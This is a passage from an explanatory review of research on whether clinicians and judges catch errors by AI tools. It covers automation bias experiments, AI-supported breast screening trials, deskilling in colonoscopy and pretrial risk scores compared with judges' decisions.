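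Part of the explanation is that the physicians' own decisions made the label look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients and about 14 of the 30 "low" patients would recover, but the gap arises only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To see this, a physician would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but on average only about three "high" patients went untreated.

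The mistake 118 physicians made in the second experiment is harder to excuse. 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians rated the drug 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones. They had a reasonable basis for comparison among the "low" patients, since they had treated about 11 and left about 19 untreated, and the recovery rates of the two sets were on average the same. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public.

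Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or had passed any tests. Doctors are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have strong reason not to. These reasons explain the treatment decisions better than they explain the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

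Feedback on the AI's errors didn't solve the problem either. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged AI recommendations for 21 written cases. The AI was wrong in 11 of them. After each case, the clinicians learned whether the AI had been right and won or lost points accordingly. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

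On average, participants rated the wrong recommendations as less trustworthy, so they had some sense that something was wrong, but they often accepted those recommendations anyway. Most participants were nurses, and the experiment did not test their ability to diagnose, so the rates may not apply to physicians.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

A tool can also work well at first and then break down, for example after a software fault or a change in the patients it is used on. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with heart sounds. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation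 as 96%. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the fourth. In that last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block but better from the second block on, so they were overriding some of its errors. Even then, they did worse than people working without the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

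Half of the participants had to commit to their own classification before they saw the AI's, a method called cognitive forcing. It is meant to make people use the AI's answer to test their own view instead of starting from it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to catch more errors, but in the last block it was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

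That gap is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. Each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely, so a difference of this size in a single block could easily be chance. Over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well, and the experiment gives no evidence that forcing helps. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment more favourable to forcing, in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

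The forced group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so these participants still knew how to do the task. But their confidence in those answers dropped, and it dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system concluded that they themselves were at fault.

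For a single recording, that conclusion is reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the doctor should expect to be right in only one of every seven disagreements. But the doctor should also expect to disagree with the AI on only about two recordings in ten. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, this doctor would disagree with it on eight in ten. A run of disagreements like that is good evidence that the AI has failed, even though no single disagreement is. The participants had to notice this pattern without any feedback on their answers, and nearly half of them had no professional experience.

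A hospital can more easily notice such a pattern than any one doctor can, because it can count disagreements across thousands of cases. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

### Dermatologists who kept their own opinion

Some clinicians are less easily swayed. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) studied 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. They classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then saw an AI's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and could revise their answers.

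When a dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept that answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The doctors and students who looked at eardrums did so less than half the time. But when the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point.

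The dermatologists seem to have resisted the AI's errors mainly by rarely changing their minds, rather than by spotting the errors. They abandoned a right answer after wrong advice 14% of the time, and a wrong answer after right advice 10% of the time. People who could tell good advice from bad would change their answers much more often after good advice. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the lesions they got wrong at first may have been especially deceptive, and Küper and colleagues did find slightly more reliance on correct advice overall. By keeping their first answers, the dermatologists preserved 487 correct diagnoses but also kept 1,245 wrong ones that the AI could have corrected.

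A small simulation study offers better evidence that doctors can recognise dangerous advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw either a safe or an unsafe recommendation from an AI and could change their doses.

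The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. Their fluid doses differed about as much from the unsafe recommendations (155 ml an hour) as from the safe ones (171 ml an hour), so they apparently did not steer away from unsafe advice about fluid.

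### How far does experience help?

Two further experiments compared clinicians by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians judged whether real children's records suggested autism, using an AI that labelled relevant behaviours and proposed an answer.

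The table gives the share of cases in which clinicians reached the right answer although the AI was wrong. For the aneurysm scans, the right answer was to rate a falsely marked scan as unremarkable.

| Experiment | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 20% | 46% |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 17% | 36% |
| Aneurysm scans | 23% | 63% |
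| Leroy and colleagues, autism records | 0% | 67% |

Experienced clinicians did better in all four. The last two rows are based on very little data, since the aneurysm experiment had about three readers at each experience level and the autism figures come from ten decisions in total.

In the eardrum experiment, experienced clinicians did better largely because they knew more to begin with, rather than because they were harder to mislead. Doctors with at least 11 years of experience were right about the three critical photographs 56% of the time when unaided, and the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Medical students started at 35% and dropped 18 points. The experienced doctors lost a smaller share of their initial accuracy, about a third compared with half for the students, but they clearly weren't immune.

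Among the aneurysm readers, by contrast, the AI's false marks changed the ratings of the least experienced but not the most experienced. Without the AI, both groups rated 63% of these scans unremarkable. With the false marks, the share fell to 23% among the least experienced.

In other studies, experience made no visible difference. Schlicker and colleagues found that it had no effect in the heart-sound trial, though only 11 of their participants were beyond residency. The physicians in the drug experiments had been practising for more than ten years on average and made the same error as the public. Küper and colleagues, however, found that dermatologists with more experience relied less on the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

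Expertise in the particular task may protect clinicians from an AI's errors much more than general medical seniority does. A very experienced radiologist has seen thousands of harmless vessels that resemble an aneurysm, whereas nobody had any experience with the invented disease. If this explanation is right, a hospital that wants someone to catch an AI's errors should care more about how many similar cases that person has judged without help than about their rank. However, none of these experiments tested the explanation directly. Even the experts in the table failed to correct between a third and two thirds of the AI's errors.

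### Why catch rates in practice may differ

Participants in these experiments usually had no patient to examine, no colleague to ask and no chance to see how an illness developed, all of which could help a doctor. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. Participants also knew that no real patient would suffer from a mistake, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

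However, AI errors are probably rarer at work than in these experiments. The AI was wrong in 14% of cases in the eardrum experiment, 30% in the mammogram experiment, half in the flawed arm of the chatbot trial and just over half in the experiment with nurses. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that failed this often. If rare AI errors are easier to miss, as rare targets are in image searches, clinicians could catch a smaller share of them at work than they did in these experiments.

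The choice of errors also matters. Researchers who invent a system's mistakes can put them on cases that ordinary doctors find easy, while a real system may fail mostly on cases that doctors also find hard. The aneurysm experiment avoided this problem by using false marks from a real AI, but the heart-sound trial deliberately spread cases of similar difficulty across its blocks.

Because these biases run in opposite directions, a figure such as 45.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often senior radiologists catch AI errors in a working clinic. Trials in routine care can show whether patients do better when their doctors have an AI, but they seldom record which of its answers were wrong and what the doctor did about each one. A hospital would need that information before relying on its doctors to catch the errors.

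## What happens when clinicians use AI in routine care?

The strongest evidence that human oversight can work comes from breast screening. Radiologists in a screening programme read hundreds of sets of X-ray images a week, nearly all from healthy women, and call back the few whose images look suspicious. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every set, although radiologists are scarce. Two large studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, tested whether radiologists do better with AI.

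### Who reads which scan

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images. With AI, a program called Transpara first gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

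The program also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or more, and flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to keep the marks hidden until they finished their own reading. They were supposed to recall every woman with an extra-high-risk flag unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

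In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a different arrangement at 12 German sites. In their study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read every woman's images, and in the AI group at least one of them used the program Vara MG. The program tagged 59% of that group's examinations as "normal" before anyone read them.

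The program had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations. The radiologist first read these images without help. If she judged them clear, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert. If either radiologist suspected cancer, at least three radiologists discussed the case before recalling the woman.

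### More cancers at the same rate of false alarms

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, 76 more than those without it. The AI group raised almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765) and did 44% fewer readings.

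The PRAIM result points the same way but is less certain, because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The table gives the detection rates after Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. The raw rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Staff from Vara, the company that makes the AI software, co-wrote the study.

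Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this final result of MASAI, which was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

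The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, which they narrowly did. They could not show that it reduces interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), point out that the trial was too small to show this.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of all the cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% for screening without it. Although AI screening found 76 more cancers, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about the second possibility, as 53 of the extra cancers were invasive and they found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding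 tissue. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Where the radiologists made a difference

Neither study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so in principle the AI could account for all of the benefit, with the radiologists adding nothing or even making the results worse.

The MASAI figures make this unlikely for false alarms. Transpara gave its highest score to 3,800 women, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in total. They were told to recall all women with an extra-high-risk flag except the obvious false alarms, yet they recalled only 39% of the 655 who had one and chose not to recall the other 400 or so. Only about 82 women in the whole AI group went on to have an interval cancer. Even if all 82 had been among those 400, the radiologists would have been right not to recall roughly four in five.

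These radiologists were clearly selective about accepting the AI's output, whereas many clinicians in experiments with planted errors accepted incorrect output. The PRAIM radiologists were selective too, rejecting 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw. The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though in some cases the other radiologist might have caught them. Only longer follow-up will show how many of the rejected alerts had also flagged cancers.

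Human review was much less useful for the scans that the AI tagged "normal". Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women with such scans, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 94 false alarms for each cancer, compared with about six for the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" scans. Compared with screening without AI, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher (the actual figure was 17.6%), and recalls would have been 15% lower (the actual figure was 2.5%).

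A screening programme could reasonably decide that detecting 20 cancers is worth 1,885 false alarms, but it should make that choice knowingly. It now also has less demanding options. In *ScreenTrustCAD*, a trial summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, an AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

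An AI's performance can change when it moves to a new place, which is one reason to keep people involved. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a study that ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service. The cases differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers needed to reset the threshold for calling a scan suspicious. Staff who never look at the scans the AI labels normal would need another way to notice such a shift.

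### Why breast screening suits human oversight

A radiologist reading a mammogram only has to decide whether to recall the woman. If the AI marks a spot, the radiologist can check it by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. He presents this as a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly.

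The readers were also experienced. Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had read screening images for more than five years. In PRAIM, radiologists had training in what the tags and alerts meant before using the software.

People tend to miss rare targets, and MASAI also reduced this problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the same share applied in MASAI, nearly 8% of the women with a score of 10 had a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly so that they would look harder where cancer was likely and raise fewer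 false alarms where it wasn't.

This makes a cancer easier to miss when the AI gives it a low score, because only one radiologist reads the scan and she has been told to expect nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. The experiment was small and used a set of scans with unusually many AI errors, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in a clinic. In MASAI, any such losses were evidently smaller than the gains elsewhere.

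Another advantage of screening is that doctors eventually find out who had cancer. Biopsies settle most suspicious cases, and cancer registries record the cancers that screening missed. Radiologists in MASAI found 20% more cancers with AI than without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, and come to trust it more, as they saw the results for women they had recalled.

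Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that an outside evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to judge how the model performed overall.

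In the screening studies, difficult cases also got a second review. MASAI kept two readers for the highest-risk scans and held 2,023 consensus meetings in the AI group, so a single radiologist's mistake about a suspicious scan was less likely to decide the outcome. However, none of these features has been tested separately, and one or two may matter far more than the others.

### Language models that outscore the doctors using them

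The results are less encouraging when doctors use a language model to diagnose patients. In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Blinded experts scored the physicians' reasoning, and according to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

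On this test, submitting the model's answers without physician review would have produced a higher score. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, or stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test either explanation. If the second is right, the physicians' main problem was that they relied on the model too little, not too much (automation bias).

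The physicians were not quite acting as overseers, though, because they could consult GPT-4 as they pleased and nobody asked them to approve or reject a finished answer. A doctor who never asks the model the right question can't benefit from it, which is a different failure from misjudging its advice.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors perform better. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* reports on a study, published in April 2026, in which OpenAI's o1-series models outperformed physicians on six reasoning tasks, including the assessment of new emergency patients. The study compared the models with doctors, not with doctors using the models, so it doesn't directly measure oversight. Thomas Buckley, one of the study's lead authors, told TechTarget that doctors also draw on physical examinations and medical images, and that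 some of this work is still hard or impossible for AI. He wants clinical trials to establish what the models can do in practice.

Oversight can fail for images as well as for language. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

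These were also trained readers doing a visual task, so those two features don't guarantee success. One possible difference is that MASAI used the AI to decide how many radiologists read each scan, which could help even if they paid little attention to its advice.

Some evidence also suggests that doctors can improve a language model's writing. In an experiment with scenarios from intensive care, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports that an estimated 85% of the ratings for AI drafts revised by physicians were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by the AI alone. This fits the better results that Vaccaro and colleagues found for open-ended tasks. But the experiment was done at one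 hospital, and the ratings don't show how a text would affect a grieving family.

### How few studies follow the patient

Most studies of doctors using AI end once the doctor has made a decision, before anyone knows whether the patient benefited. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 121 (86%) reported positive results, but these could include faster work or staff satisfaction with the system. The studies usually measured short-term performance on a task.

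Only 4 of 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patients' clinical outcomes in real care, although this is the area where one would most expect researchers to do so. One study counted asthma attacks, another tracked deaths from sepsis, and the other two looked at heart procedures and operations.

An accurate decision can still fail to help the patient. A doctor may spot a problem earlier with AI, but the patient gains nothing if no treatment appointment is available. Strong and colleagues also found that clinicians often had new work, such as checking the AI's outputs and resolving disagreements with them, which simple measures of speed can leave out.

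The 86% figure is even weaker evidence of whether clinicians catch AI errors. Of the 140 studies, 57 measured trust in the AI, and only 6 of those compared how much people relied on the system with how often that reliance was warranted. Strong and colleagues add that the studies seldom mentioned deskilling, which is losing a skill by leaving it to a machine, and did not systematically follow clinicians to see whether it happened.

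### Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. An AI can draw a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp. In one randomised trial described by Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of examinations with the AI, compared with 40.4% without it.

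In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors detected adenomas without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it into routine practice but still did some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors were all experienced. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%).

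The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If the AI caused the drop, these doctors had become worse at finding the growths that the AI doesn't mark, which is what an overseer has to do. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they had AI, which suggests one way this could happen.

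But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and as Sánchez points out, other things may have changed between those periods. Patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas in ways the adjustment missed. There could also have been a seasonal effect or a decline that had already begun. Three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

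A later Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

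The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was gone. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last.

The trial is not a direct replication, because Pedersen and colleagues tested the doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the colonoscopies without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss of skill fades once doctors stop using AI. In that case, doctors who give up AI would recover their skill, but doctors at a hospital that uses it every day might still be worse at catching what it misses.

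The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real effect. Its uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in finding them. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

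Pedersen and colleagues cite another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after the AI was introduced. That study ran for three years, so doctors' growing experience could again have offset some harm. Together, these studies make a large and lasting loss of skill seem less likely than the Polish result alone did. They don't rule out a smaller loss, or one that persists for as long as doctors keep using the AI.

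The MASAI trial can't show whether radiologists' skills decline when they always use AI, because they worked without it in about half of their sessions. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. A programme that adopts AI for every woman would take away their practice at reading without it. The programme could preserve some of that practice by having radiologists read without AI in some sessions, and their results in those sessions would also show whether they were getting worse.

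## Do judges improve on the risk scores they may override?

It is hard to tell whether judges improve on the risk scores they receive, because courts never learn what a defendant kept in jail would have done outside. Breast screening programmes, by contrast, eventually learn about most of the cancers they missed.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the case is over, and on what conditions. People who work in four large urban courts told Esthappan (2024), in interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, that the hearing lasts from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often five. In that time the judge has to predict the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested again. Eleven states, and 228 counties in other states, use risk scores to help judges make this prediction.

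### How a risk score reaches the judge

Most pretrial risk scores are simple sums of points. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use, is typical. Its developers used a dataset of 750,000 observations to find which facts correlated with misconduct, and gave each of nine risk factors a whole number of points (Albright 2024, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

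Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe a similar tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. It adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

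The judge sees both scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also contains facts that the algorithm ignores, such as a description of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warning from a court officer that the defendant threatens a victim. These facts are the best reason to expect that a judge could improve on the scores.

The scores leave a lot of room for improvement. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to commit misconduct would get a higher score than one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

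### Nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done

Suppose 100 defendants have the same high score. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of those 60 commit misconduct. The table shows three possibilities for the other 40.

| How well the judge chose | Misconduct by the 60 released | Misconduct the 40 detained would have committed | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She detained the riskier defendants | 12 (20%) | 24 (60%) | 36 |
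| She could not tell them apart | 12 (20%) | 8 (20%) | 20 |
| She detained the safer defendants | 12 (20%) | 2 (5%) | 14 |

The court's records are the same in all three rows, although the judge is excellent in the first and harmful in the last. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes can be recorded. The problem also affects tests of the score, since the true risk of defendants with this score could be 36% or 14%. Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score doesn't solve this, because it assumes the second row is correct.

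Angelova and colleagues calculated that if they assumed nothing about the detained defendants in the city they studied, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The researchers used differences between judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant were released. The court assigned judges to shifts in a way that was close to random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The misconduct rate among defendants released by a judge who released nearly everyone was therefore close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to include the defendants most judges would detain. They repeated this for defendants below a series of score cut-offs to estimate how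 much misconduct there would be if the court released only people below each cut-off.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a judge who jailed almost everybody would seem good at assessing risk because few defendants would be free to commit misconduct. For example, they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with a rule that releases the 85% with the lowest scores. If the defendants she released committed more misconduct than those the rule would have released, she was worse than the rule at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

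### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. On average, the misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The paper later appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same split.

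They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random, but this claim is less secure. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct, so judges on average detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way. At the top of that range, about 21% of the detained would have committed misconduct, and the judges' choices would have been better than chance.

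The 90% figure is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used upper and lower bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated machine-learning model outperformed 95% of them.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm uses, so their success did not come from deferring to it. A career in law enforcement was the only characteristic that predicted which judges did better. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though this estimate is rough because there were only 62 judges.

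The two groups apparently differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignores. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact is closely related to risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors that do predict misconduct, such as a perceived threat to others. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail.

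The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested, and the case gave no information about the next defendant.

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise). But the judges averaged only about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how any particular judge performs. That makes it hard for a court to leave discretion to the better judges and take it away from the rest. The researchers suggest instead teaching judges which of the extra facts matter, but the study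 did not test this.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. The trial tested whether a judge decides better with the score than without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing chooses between cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to be released, and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation.

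The researchers defined a false positive as cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and a false negative as a signature bond for someone who was arrested again. Selective labels hide the number of false positives, but randomisation still reveals whether the score changes that number. Because of randomisation, the cases with and without the score contain about the same share of people who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. If judges with the score give fewer of those people a signature bond, they must be giving more of them cash bail, which means more false positives.

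In 1,891 first-arrest cases, giving judges the score did not significantly change either kind of error or the total. Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they had it, so they did look at it, but they still departed from it in roughly 30% of cases.

The researchers also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, with no clear reduction in false negatives. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judges. The judges' decisions are preferable to the PSA's if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. If new arrests are given more relative weight, the data were not enough to tell which was better.

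These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. The final results could differ.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies measured different things, so they may not conflict, even though one seems to support letting the algorithm decide and the other seems to oppose it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including how many people were recommended for cash bail.

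Both results could be true of the same court. Suppose, for example, that 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released on a signature bond.

| Who decides | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Released, then arrested again | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, using its own cut-off | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Judge | 20 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Tool, limited to the 20 highest scores | 20 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

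The tool's recommendations contain more errors than the judge's decisions, including far more unnecessary cash bail. But when the cut-off is adjusted so that the tool recommends cash bail as often as the judge imposes it, the tool makes fewer errors, both in requiring bail and in not requiring it. The tool therefore ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does, but its original cut-off is too strict.

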